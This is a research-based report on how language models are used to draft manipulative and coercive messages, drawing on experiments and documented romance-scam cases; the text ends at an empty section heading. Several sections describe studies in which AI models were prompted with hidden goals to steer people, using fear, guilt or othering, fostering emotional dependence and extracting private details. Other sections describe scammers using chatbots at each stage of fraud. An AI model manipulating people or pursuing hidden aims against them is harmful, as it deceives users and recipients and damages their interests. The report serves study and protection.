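# Language models used to write manipulative and coercive messages: documented cases and the difficulty of detecting them

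## Persuasion, manipulation and coercion, and how a language model comes to write them

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to written requests. People use these programs, through chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to draft emails, job applications and letters of complaint. Some people also use them to draft messages that deceive, pressure, seduce or frighten others. Fraudsters, extortionists, stalkers and abusive partners sent such messages long before language models existed, using most of the same tactics.

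The sender asks a model for a message, the model writes it, and the recipient reads it, usually without knowing that a model was involved. *AI-Mediated Communication*, by Hancock, Naaman and Levy, defines the term in its title as any interpersonal communication in which a system modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf. This includes both a friendlier reply suggested by a phone and a love letter written entirely by a machine.

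This report is about people who use a language model to manipulate or coerce someone else. Chatbots that manipulate their own users are a separate problem, though much of the vocabulary comes from research on them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), a paper largely from Google DeepMind, covers both. It includes text that one person can use word for word on another, and excludes general information about how to persuade. However, its definitions describe effects on "users". When someone uses a model to write to another person, the user is the sender, but the effects fall on the recipient, who may have no account with the company that provides the model and may never have agreed to its terms.

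### How a model writes to order

Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of human writing. This writing includes apologies, love letters, sales copy and the ransom notes in crime novels. The model learns the patterns of all of them, and at this stage it is trained on guilt trips in the same way as on comforting letters.

A second stage of training teaches the predictor to follow instructions. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they preferred. After that, a sender need only describe the recipient, the aim and the tone. A service's operator can also give the model a persona, such as a tutor or a sales agent, through a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before every conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues discuss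 assigning the model a role, such as a neutral news reporter, to make its output less manipulative, but they warn that the method is fragile. Assigning a role can also make output more manipulative. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to give Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and, in one condition, to make it pursue that goal with specific manipulative tactics.

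Developers also train models to refuse some requests, but a model can only respond to what the conversation reveals. An open request for a blackmail letter makes its purpose clear. If someone asks for a warm note to an old acquaintance and plans to use it to manipulate that person, the request itself doesn't reveal the plan.

Many services add a moderation filter, a separate classifier that labels text as breaking a content rule. According to El-Sayed and colleagues, the better filters came from showing a model between 100 and 10,000 labelled examples. Cheaper ones worked from a description of the forbidden content and few or no examples, and the paper calls them a "feeble defence" against a determined adversary. The survey dates from 2024 and covers older filters, so it is a poor guide to how well current ones perform. It does show that a filter needs a category of text that people can describe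 and label.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user and approve of what the user does, creates an additional problem when the text is for a third person, because the model has only the sender's version of events. If he describes his former girlfriend as cold and ungrateful, a sycophantic model will write the message as if she were. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Wei and colleagues in which larger models were more sycophantic than smaller ones and agreed with wrong answers even in arithmetic. They also cite evidence that training on human preferences can encourage sycophancy.

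All of this assumes that a company runs the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it themselves. The model then has no filter unless the new operator installs one, further training can weaken its refusals, and the developer never sees the conversations.

### Rational persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and nudging

Rational persuasion is influence by relevant facts and reasons that the recipient is free to weigh. It can include emotion. A daughter who writes to her father that his drinking frightens her is giving him a true and relevant reason, and El-Sayed and colleagues count relevant emotional information as part of sound deliberation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts a model that gives someone facts for a well-informed health decision with one that uses fear to push them into a bad decision.

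Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason about a choice. Philosophers do not agree on what its many forms have in common. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups most theories by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Some philosophers combine these, and others doubt that any definition will cover every case.

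*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that manipulation is hidden influence, which exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making without the person knowing or being able to find out easily. This definition fits fraud well, since a fraudster's affection stops working once the victim sees what it is for, but it fits nagging and guilt trips badly, because the target of a guilt trip generally knows what is going on. Susser and colleagues reply that these are mostly failed attempts at concealment, and that once people notice an influence they can take it into account like any other.

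The reply seems too optimistic about close relationships. A woman may recognise her partner's guilt trip and still give in to avoid three days of silence. The definition used here therefore does not require concealment. Robert Noggle has tried to unify trickery and pressure by treating both as ways of inducing a mistake. On his account, someone under manipulative pressure acts against her own better judgement. But the woman who gives in may be judging her situation accurately, in which case what happens to her is closer to coercion.

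Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. Most writers cited here treat it as a special case of manipulation. An accurate message can also manipulate, as when a sender lists real sacrifices to make the recipient feel indebted to him.

Coercion is influence by threat or force that removes a person's acceptable options. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished it from manipulation, arguing that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". A message cannot exert force, so written coercion consists of threats. In 2024 El-Sayed and colleagues called the coercive capabilities of AI systems largely hypothetical. That assessment does not apply to a human sender who has the means to carry out a threat, such as photographs, an address or physical force, and needs the model only for the wording.

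Threats can be hard to tell from offers because the difference depends on the baseline. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* explains that a threat proposes to make someone worse off than the baseline, and an offer proposes to make them better off. Robert Nozick gives the example of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does as he asks. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morally ought to happen. Nozick classes it as a threat because the slave prefers the moral baseline. By the same reasoning, a man who rages whenever his wife goes out is threatening her when he writes that he will stay calm tonight if she is home by ten, even if the message is polite and conciliatory.

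According to Kiener, blackmail exerts undue pressure even when the threatened act is legitimate in itself, such as reporting a crime, because it ties that act to a demand. Kiener also notes that theorists disagree on whether a threat that fails counts as coercion. When judging messages, it makes more sense to treat coercion as a technique, since the sender has written the same thing whether or not the recipient pays.

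Nudging means changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. A cafeteria manager does it by putting fruit at eye level, and the sender of a message does it by presenting one plan as the default and mentioning the other last. Whether nudges count as manipulation is disputed. Susser and colleagues say it depends on whether the nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or helps correct it.

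Philosophers also disagree about whether a program that intends nothing can manipulate anyone. The question is less pressing when a person sends the message, because the sender usually intends to manipulate. It is harder to judge a man who wants his former girlfriend to answer, gives no thought to how he gets her to, and sends whatever the model writes, including an attempt to make her feel guilty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron holds that manipulation requires only the aim of getting someone to do what one wants and recklessness about the means. By that standard he has manipulated her, even if he barely read the message.

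### Eight manipulative cues

Researchers mark up messages using manipulative cues, which are identifiable tactics in a text, because definitions at this level do not help with that task. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind track eight cues, chosen from the longer 2024 list after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The right-hand column below gives examples from private life.

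| Cue | What the tactic does | How it may look in a personal message |
|---|---|---|
| False promises | Tempts the recipient with a reward that the sender cannot ensure and that is very unlikely to come | Guaranteed returns, or a wedding after one last payment |
| False urgency or scarcity | Stresses a short deadline or a rare chance to force a quick decision | An emergency that leaves no time to ring anyone |
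| Appeal to guilt | Makes the recipient feel that acting, or failing to act, is wrong or harmful | A list of everything the sender has given up |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a real danger or invents one | Predictions that the recipient will end up alone |
| Doubt in environment | Undermines trust in other people, the news or institutions | Hints that friends are jealous or that the bank is lying |
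| Doubt in perception | Questions the recipient's memory, abilities or view of events; includes gaslighting | Denial that a quarrel ever took place |
| Othering and maligning | Divides people into "us" and "them" and blames "them" unfairly | The couple against her family |
| Social conformity pressure | Presses the recipient to follow the norms of a person, a group or society | Claims that every normal couple shares passwords |

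Akbulut and colleagues tested the model on public policy, finance and health, and their list has gaps when applied to private messages. It leaves out threats because they treat coercion as a separate matter. It also leaves out flattery and pretended common interests, which may make up nearly all of the first weeks of a romance fraud. The longer map that El-Sayed and colleagues published in 2024 includes threats, and it puts flattery and pretended common interests under trust and rapport.

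A cue is not proof of manipulation. A woman who writes to her sister, "Your husband is lying to you about our parents," casts doubt on the recipient's environment, but she may be right. An appeal to guilt may also be fair, because guilt can be the proper response to having done something wrong.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm that influence can cause. Process harm is the damage that manipulation itself does to a person's autonomy or the soundness of her reasoning. Outcome harm is what follows from the changed belief or action, such as lost savings, an injury or a broken friendship. In their account, manipulation always involves process harm, even when it fails or turns out well. Rational persuasion involves no process harm, but it can still lead to outcome harm. In one of their examples, sound arguments persuade a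 person to eat more healthily, and she then develops an eating disorder.

A harmful process can also lead to a good outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a hypothetical case in which a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Most people would probably excuse the friend, but many would still think it better if he had found an honest way to do it. That discomfort is the case for counting process harm as a harm at all.

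Some philosophers dispute that manipulation undermines autonomy or is typically bad. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation leaves its target free to choose and that courtship depends on a good deal of it. Shlomo Cohen thinks it is not typically bad, because small manipulations smooth over much social awkwardness. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy has to be shown empirically.

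These objections have some force against treating every manipulative message as a serious wrong. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, observed that a large portion of the wrongs people commonly do to each other, especially to friends and loved ones, are forms of manipulation. If process harm alone made a message seriously wrong, many ordinary messages would qualify, whether or not a model wrote them. Cases of fraud, extortion and abuse are usually grave because of their outcomes, which occur after the model has finished writing.

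### Vulnerability

The same message can seriously harm one person and have no effect on another. Vulnerability here means anything that makes a person easier to deceive, pressure or frighten, whether lasting or temporary. An anxious temperament and most effects of old age are lasting. Bereavement, loneliness, an urgent debt and fear of a partner may pass, but they can matter more than temperament while they last. El-Sayed and colleagues list age, mental health, personality, knowledge of the subject and the timing of a message among the factors that affect how easily people are persuaded.

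Susser and colleagues were concerned with companies that detect such states from data. They cite a 2017 newspaper report, based on internal Facebook documents, that the company could work out when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used the information to target advertisements. An abusive partner doesn't need such a system, because he already knows what his victim fears and can include it in his request to the model. In El-Sayed and colleagues' ranking of mechanisms, adapting a message to its reader does little harm in itself, but it makes the harmful tactics more effective.

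Manipulation can also create the vulnerability it exploits. If a manipulator teaches someone to doubt her own memory, she will rely more heavily on the manipulator.

People in a weak position also manipulate others, often because they have no safer way to get what they need. The eSafety Commissioner's *Coercive control*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, notes that people who live with a controlling partner often try to manage that partner to keep themselves safe. A woman in that position might ask a model for a soothing but false message about where she has been. The message would be deceptive by the definitions above, but it may be the most sensible one she can send.

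### The same words from two senders

A friend might send the message "Text me when you get home" after an evening out because she wants to know that the recipient is safe. If no answer comes, she will worry a little, perhaps ring, and forget about it the next day.

Now a controlling partner sends the same message. Over the past year he has asked where she is, who she is with and why she took so long to reply. The last time she forgot to answer, he shouted until two in the morning. She reads the message as an order and leaves the party early.

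The two texts are identical, and neither contains any of the eight cues, a false statement or an explicit threat. The consequences of not replying differ, and they depend entirely on the relationship and its history. Ignoring the friend's text matters little, but the partner's text is coercive because replying is the only acceptable option the recipient has left.

The partner's message is also part of a pattern of coercive control, in which one person dominates another, usually a partner or former partner, through behaviour over time. The eSafety Commissioner's guide says that no single behaviour or incident amounts to coercive control, that abusers may describe their behaviour as care or concern, and that it may seem harmless to outsiders who see it only once or twice. One of its examples is a flame emoji from someone who has previously threatened to burn the recipient.

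A model asked to write either message has no reason to refuse, and neither message contains anything for a filter to label. The case fits Patricia Greenspan's account, in which manipulation is wrong because it violates the terms of the particular relationship, and those terms differ from one relationship to the next.

An emotional apology is even harder to classify. Suppose a man has frightened his partner and asks a model to help him say sorry. The draft admits what he did, describes how it must have felt for her, asks for nothing and promises that he will get help. He may mean every word and need help only because he is bad at writing, or he may have noticed that a good apology brings her back within a day or so and want one for that purpose. The two cases can differ only in his intention, so even his partner, who knows the history that the model does not, cannot tell from the text whether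 the apology is manipulative.

When a model helps him write the apology, she loses one clue to whether he means it. People tend to read a carefully worded apology as a sign that the sender cares, but a draft that took ten seconds is weak evidence that he took care over it or that he cares about her. This does not make the help dishonest, any more than dressing well for an interview is dishonest. Sincerity is also a matter of degree. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives lavish presents to make neglectful relatives feel guilty, though she does not consciously intend it. An apology can similarly be heartfelt when he sends it and still be part of a cycle. His conduct over the following months would be better evidence, but she has to decide tonight whether to answer.

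## How far messages written by language models change beliefs and behaviour

Researchers distinguish between propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative cues, and efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it. They measure the two separately because a message may contain many manipulative cues without persuading its reader, or persuade without using any. Akbulut and colleagues measured both for Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people, of whom 3,590 lived in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

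### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

The participants came from crowd-working platforms, where people do short online tasks for small payments. In each country, the researchers ran one experiment each on public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants first rated their opinion from 0 to 100, such as how much they supported a policy. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions.

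In the explicit-instruction condition, the researchers used the system prompt to give the model a hidden goal, such as steering the participant towards a risky fund, and told it to use particular manipulative cues. In the hidden-goal condition, they gave the model a goal but did not tell it to use cues, and they forbade it to invent misinformation or deceive. Participants in both conditions exchanged messages with the model for at least five turns. In the static-card condition, instead of talking to a model, participants turned over cards with short arguments that the researchers had chosen to favour one side, so everyone in the experiment received one-sided information.

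Afterwards the participants gave their opinion again. The researchers counted a belief as flipped if the participant started on the opposite side of the midpoint from the model or the cards and ended on the same side. They counted it as strengthened if the participant started on the same side, or exactly in the middle, and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, an opponent of a policy who went from 40 to 15 had strengthened their belief.

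The researchers also tested behaviour in two ways. First, they asked participants to make a commitment that involved no money, either by signing a petition in the policy experiments or by asking to speak to a financial or health adviser in the others. The second test involved participants' own pay. In the policy experiments, they could donate part of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to a civic group. In finance, they could stake a small extra bonus on the portfolio they had just put together, and in health, they could give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The civic groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end.

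Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who did not. After the finance cards, 99 people had strengthened their belief and 489 had not, which gives odds of about 0.20. After a conversation with the explicitly instructed model, the numbers were 316 and 328, which gives odds of about 0.96. Dividing the second odds by the first gives an odds ratio of 4.76, where 1 would mean no difference. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio makes the difference look larger than percentages do. Here the share of people who strengthened their belief was 17% after the cards and 49% after the conversation, a little under three times as high.

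The table gives the odds ratios for each outcome compared with the static cards. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

| Outcome | Condition | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Explicit instruction | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| | Hidden goal only | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Flipped belief | Explicit instruction | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
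| | Hidden goal only | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
| Petition or request for advice | Explicit instruction | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| | Hidden goal only | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Money | Explicit instruction | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |
| | Hidden goal only | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |

The model had its largest effects in finance, where 62% of people staked some of their bonus after talking to the explicitly instructed model, compared with 52% after the cards. In public policy it changed opinions and won signatures, but the rise in donations was too small to distinguish from chance. In health it had no measurable effect on behaviour, and when given only a hidden goal, it strengthened beliefs less than the cards did.

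### More cues without more effect

In the public policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one manipulative cue when it was explicitly instructed to use them. The rate was 8.8% when the model was given only a hidden goal, so it sometimes used such cues without being told to. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and othering.

Explicit instruction produced more than three times as many responses containing cues as a hidden goal alone, but the two versions of the model did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. Among eligible participants, 56% strengthened their belief when the model was explicitly instructed and 55% when it had only a hidden goal. Donations came to 14.7% and 14.6%, respectively. With roughly 500 to 700 people on each side of the belief comparisons, the experiment could have missed a true difference of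 several percentage points, but the effect clearly did not come close to tripling.

Results in finance and health were more mixed. Explicit instruction raised the share of strengthened beliefs from 42% to 49% in finance and from 50% to 59% in health, and in health it also raised the share of flipped beliefs from 41% to 55%. It made no significant difference to behaviour in either subject. It is unclear whether the cues caused the changes in belief, because Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, the only subject on which they had validated their automated rater. The prompt that gave the model only a hidden goal also banned deception, so some of the extra effect of explicit instruction may have come from bolder claims.

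In the policy conversations, people changed their beliefs less often when the model had appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it had maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the participant's environment. No cue of this kind correlated significantly with behaviour. The model may have turned to guilt when a participant was already resisting, so these correlations do not show that appealing to guilt makes people less likely to change their beliefs.

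The cue rates are approximate. A second language model counted the cues, and it matched expert labels on 95% of clear examples but human labels on only 57% of a set of difficult ones. The rates also depend on who the model is talking to. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated ones, cues appeared in 64.5% of responses with explicit instructions and 22.3% with only a hidden goal.

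### The effect of conversation itself

Comparing the two versions of the model shows what the instruction to manipulate adds, apart from the difference over deception. Comparing either version with the static cards also includes the effect of conversation, since only the model can answer objections. No condition had an honest model argue openly for one side, so the experiments cannot separate the two.

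Conversation itself can make a model considerably more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, in which 19 models tried to persuade participants on political issues. Conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that dialogue may also have helped people in their study engage with the technical details of the funds. The stronger effect may extend to messages between people if the sender pastes each reply into a model and sends back its answer, whereas a single letter written by a model has only the weaker effect of a static message.

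The cards also varied in strength. King reports that the AI was least effective at manipulating people on health, which is true relative to the cards. In absolute terms, more of the eligible participants strengthened their belief after talking to the explicitly instructed model about health (59%) than about finance (49%). But 58% did so with the health cards alone, compared with 17% with the finance cards. The researchers presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, which people may find more convincing than the views of financial analysts. The model may also have performed worse on health, perhaps because of its safety training. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other two subjects.

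Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. In policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to make commitments and give up money, even though they strengthened their beliefs less often. However, these totals pool all three conditions, including the one in which people only saw cards, so they do not establish that Indians are easier for an AI to manipulate. Indian participants may have been more willing in general to say yes to researchers.

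### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of advice people commonly seek from chatbots. Each of the 1,035 participants, from the US and the UK, picked a question about education or career, money, privacy, health or relationships and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns.

The model had a hidden incentive in four of the six conditions. Harmful incentives included making the user emotionally dependent on the chatbot, extracting private details and promoting purchases. Each had a beneficial counterpart, such as encouraging the user to seek support from people they knew. In three of the six conditions, the researchers also gave the model a profile of the participant to test the effect of tailoring.

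Participants rated their agreement with a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. With a hidden incentive, their ratings moved an average of 5.83 points in the direction of that incentive, and without one they moved 1.44 points. The difference is statistically significant but small, at a fifth of a standard deviation, and the median participant who faced a hidden incentive moved only two points.

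The harmful incentives shifted beliefs by about ten points, whether or not the model had a profile, while the beneficial ones produced no detectable shift towards their goal. The tactics cannot explain the gap, because the software drew them in the same way in both cases. Shen and colleagues think that participants' beliefs had more room to shift in the harmful direction. Many participants presumably agreed from the start that rest and friends are good for them, and few began by thinking they should confide in a chatbot. If so, the gap reflects participants' initial beliefs more than any special power of harmful aims.

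In a smaller replication using Gemini 2.5 Flash, 115 people moved an average of 15.8 points, compared with 15.7 in the original study. This average counts movement in either direction, so it does not confirm that Gemini steered people towards its hidden incentive.

Shen and colleagues also found that none of the existing methods they tested for detecting manipulation in text correlated well with the belief shifts they had measured. Language models given a whole conversation and asked to predict the participant's final rating did better. The best predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual shifts, which leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained.

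Other experiments support the conclusion that psychological tactics add less than is commonly thought. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which a covert incentive alone was nearly as effective as an incentive combined with explicit psychological strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues compared several strategies with a bare instruction to be persuasive. Supplying facts and evidence worked best and was 27% more persuasive than the bare instruction. Recasting an argument in terms of the participant's moral values was less persuasive than the bare instruction. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so even a recipient who weighs the evidence in a message carefully may be relying on false claims.

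By contrast, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, showed 120 people neutral and manipulative responses at three levels of intensity and found a larger effect at each higher level. Appeals to authority had the greatest effect, and part of it remained after a week. But the evidence is weak, partly because the participants came from academic mailing lists and online professional communities. The main measure also combines compliance and trust with emotional reaction, so a more emotional message can raise the score without persuading anyone to do anything.

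### The dispute over personal tailoring

A sender who knows something about the recipient can ask a model to tailor the message, but researchers disagree about how much this helps. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Matz and colleagues that messages a model had tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) reports a similar advantage for political adverts matched to personality. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, gave their models each participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions also age, gender, party and other details. Tailoring increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by no more than one point with any method.

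The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. According to *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), the studies in favour of tailoring indicate that people perceive tailored messages as more persuasive. People can perceive a message this way without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality altered how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they gave.

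The effect of tailoring may also depend on which traits are used. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) summarises an argument by Teeny and Matz that tailoring to demographics or opinions should not work on people who attach little importance to them, and that models should use personality or moral values instead. Shen and colleagues came close to testing this, because their profiles included both personality and moral values. Human raters found the tailored conversations much more personal than the untailored ones (3.83 against 2.00 on a five-point scale), but tailoring had no significant effect on beliefs. This is only weak evidence against Teeny and Matz's argument, because with about 690 people in the relevant conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a two-point gain in persuasion.

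Tailoring a message can also make it less effective. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* tested appeals for donations in two studies and found that personalised messages raised more than generic ones in only one of them. In both studies, messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. Tailoring is therefore riskier for a stranger, who has to guess at the recipient's character, than for someone who knows her well, such as her husband.

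The better evidence suggests that tailoring messages gives at most a small benefit to a stranger who knows only the target's answers to a questionnaire. This evidence is limited, because *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most experiments used generic messages. None of these experiments gave a model the intimate knowledge that a former partner has, so their small effects are little reassurance to someone whose ex-husband uses a model to write messages to them.

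### Older, lonely and distressed people

Fraudsters often target people who are old, lonely or recently bereaved, so average effects on crowd workers may understate the danger. The evidence on age is recent and limited. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues gave two moral dilemmas to 74 people aged 65 to 83 and 56 students aged 19 to 28. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge. Participants answered, read aloud an argument by ChatGPT for the opposite answer, and then answered again.

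In the switch dilemma, 39% of the older group and 23% of the younger group reversed their judgement, compared with 41% and 32% in the footbridge dilemma. Across both dilemmas, the difference in reversals fell just short of statistical significance, but older people moved significantly further on the scale in the switch dilemma. Older people who reversed their judgement about the footbridge scored lower on most of the cognitive tests than those who kept theirs.

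This gives some reason to expect that cognitive decline makes people easier to persuade, but only weak evidence about manipulation, because the arguments were reasoned and avoided emotional appeals. Only 9 of the 74 older people had ever used a language model, compared with 47 of the 56 students, so novelty could explain part of the difference. Nobody heard the same arguments from a human. The experiment also excluded people with a history of dementia, who are in one respect the most at risk.

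Lonely and distressed people are even harder to study. None of the experiments described here recruited people because they were lonely, grieving or afraid. Akbulut and colleagues leave vulnerable people, companionship and romance to future research, and Shen and colleagues avoided crises and severe coercion to protect their participants. King writes that Google DeepMind is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically when deeply held personal beliefs are involved. Researchers cannot ethically try to trick a recent widow out of her savings, so experiments of this kind are unlikely to provide the missing evidence.

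### From an experiment to a private message

The people in these experiments had little to lose, which could make models look more effective than they are. Someone who stakes a dollar on a fund because a chatbot praised it may still call her bank before moving her pension. Short encounters probably make models look less effective than they are, since a romance fraudster writes every day for weeks. Apart from a seven-day experiment on trust by researchers who study romance scams, almost all the work on persuasion uses single sessions. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o, which lasted nine minutes on average, was still present a month later.

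Participants also knew that they were talking to an AI. A woman who receives a love letter believes that a man who loves her wrote it, which gives her a reason to trust it that the participants did not have. Other people might find a machine's advice more convincing because it seems neutral. The experiments do not show which effect is larger, because no participants were led to believe that a person wrote the messages. Akbulut and colleagues say that they did not assess people who use a model to manipulate others. Such a sender can discard weak drafts, correct details and decide when to write.

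Above all, the participants had no history with the chatbot. They did not love it, owe it anything or fear what it would do if they refused. A rating of belief from 0 to 100 also cannot measure most coercion, because a woman who pays to keep her photographs private may have changed only her belief about what will happen if she doesn't pay.

Averages are also a poor guide to what a fraudster can achieve. Individual shifts in the study by Shen and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so some people may have shifted a lot even though the mean was small. A fraudster can write to thousands of strangers and spend time only on those who respond.

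## Romance scams, investment fraud and extortion

In a romance-baiting scam, the sender builds affection over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. The scam is also commonly called pig butchering, a name many researchers avoid because it insults the victims. Criminal groups run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, often with workers whom traffickers lured there with false job offers. Nearly everything the victim receives is text, so a language model can help the scammer at almost every step.

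Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both publish accounts of scam networks they have banned, based on what the scammers typed into their models. The companies can read the drafted messages but seldom know what happened to the recipients. Researchers and journalists have also interviewed people who worked in scam compounds.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) divides the scam into three stages: making contact, winning the target's trust and extracting money. The paper calls these stages hook, line and sinker, while OpenAI's investigators call much the same sequence the ping, the zing and the sting.

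### Contact

Scammers begin by contacting very large numbers of people. They send texts that seem meant for someone else, set up dating profiles, or comment on strangers' posts. In the first few exchanges, they find out the target's age, job, family situation and investing experience. They drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply, and keep talking to those who have money and seem lonely.

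OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a network, apparently in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write comments that opened conversations with targets. The scammers posed as young women and replied to posts by men who seemed to be over 40 and often worked in medicine. Many of the comments were about golf, and they often ended with a question to invite a reply. The results were uneven. Some comments came months or years after the original post, and some of the scammers' own posts got no response.

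OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes Operation Date Bait, in which scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fictitious dating and escort service called Klub Romantis. They paid to show these on social media to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements linked to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted and then sent him to the messaging app Telegram.

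OpenAI's investigators thought the targeted advertising did much to bring in victims. From all the scams and propaganda campaigns in the same report, they concluded that AI-written content alone did not determine how well an operation did.

### Trust

Once a target answers, the scammer moves the conversation to a private messaging app, often within days, and away from the dating site or social network whose checks might have caught the scam. The scammer then writes constantly for weeks, asks about the target's life and claims to share his interests. The scammer's character is usually attractive, successful and mildly interested in investing. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues about playing a woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. Most men would not ask for details of that job, and it made her seem not to need their money.

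At this stage the scammers in OpenAI's 2025 case used the model mostly for translation. Their main language appears to have been Chinese, so they translated the target's messages into Chinese and their own replies into Japanese or English. Less often, they gave ChatGPT a biography of the fictitious woman and asked for a reply in her voice. Both uses remove a warning sign, since clumsy English from a supposed American businesswoman attracts suspicion.

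Scammers can also buy this help ready-made. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot, marketed for romance scams, that had more than 10,000 monthly users. Users could ask it to compliment a target or draft a reply for a particular stage of the scam. The bot offered several companies' models and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. The user count doesn't directly measure the number of victims, since each user may have written to hundreds of people or to none.

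### Extraction

Eventually the character mentions money she has made from currencies, cryptocurrency or gold, often crediting a relative who works in finance. She offers to show the victim how to do the same. The trading site is fake and displays whatever gains the scammers choose. They often let the victim withdraw a small sum early on, which persuades him that the site is genuine. They then press him for larger deposits, and when he tries to withdraw more, they invent a fee or a technical fault.

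Scammers use models to write and translate these messages too, and to produce fake evidence to support them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet, that ran several kinds of fraud at once. Its members generated images of a cryptocurrency trading screen, forged passports and share-purchase confirmations. Their messages falsely promised guaranteed returns and created false urgency by warning that bonuses were about to expire. They also told targets to keep the conversations secret, so that no friend or relative could talk them out of paying.

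Operation Date Bait charged men for access to women who did not exist, rather than selling them a fake investment. On Telegram, the scammers used automated replies and human workers with ChatGPT to continue the receptionist's flirtation and offer the men membership of fake dating platforms. They also ran a Telegram feed of AI-generated announcements congratulating fictitious customers on their prizes. The receptionist then handed each man to a "mentor", who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete a series of increasingly expensive tasks, such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit.

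The scammers called the final demand the "kill". They used ChatGPT to compile daily reports listing how much they hoped to take from each target at the end. In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a data error that had never occurred. (OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at the exchange rates of the time it was about $1,200.) When a victim had sent as much as he could, they blocked him and marked the case as closed.

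A fraud victim may still hear from other scammers. In a case that OpenAI calls Operation False Witness, ChatGPT users posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to fraud. They promised to charge nothing until they had recovered everything, but still asked for deposits, consultation fees or a 15% service charge. They also used the model to forge a bar association membership card and confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from seeking help elsewhere.

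### Inside the compounds

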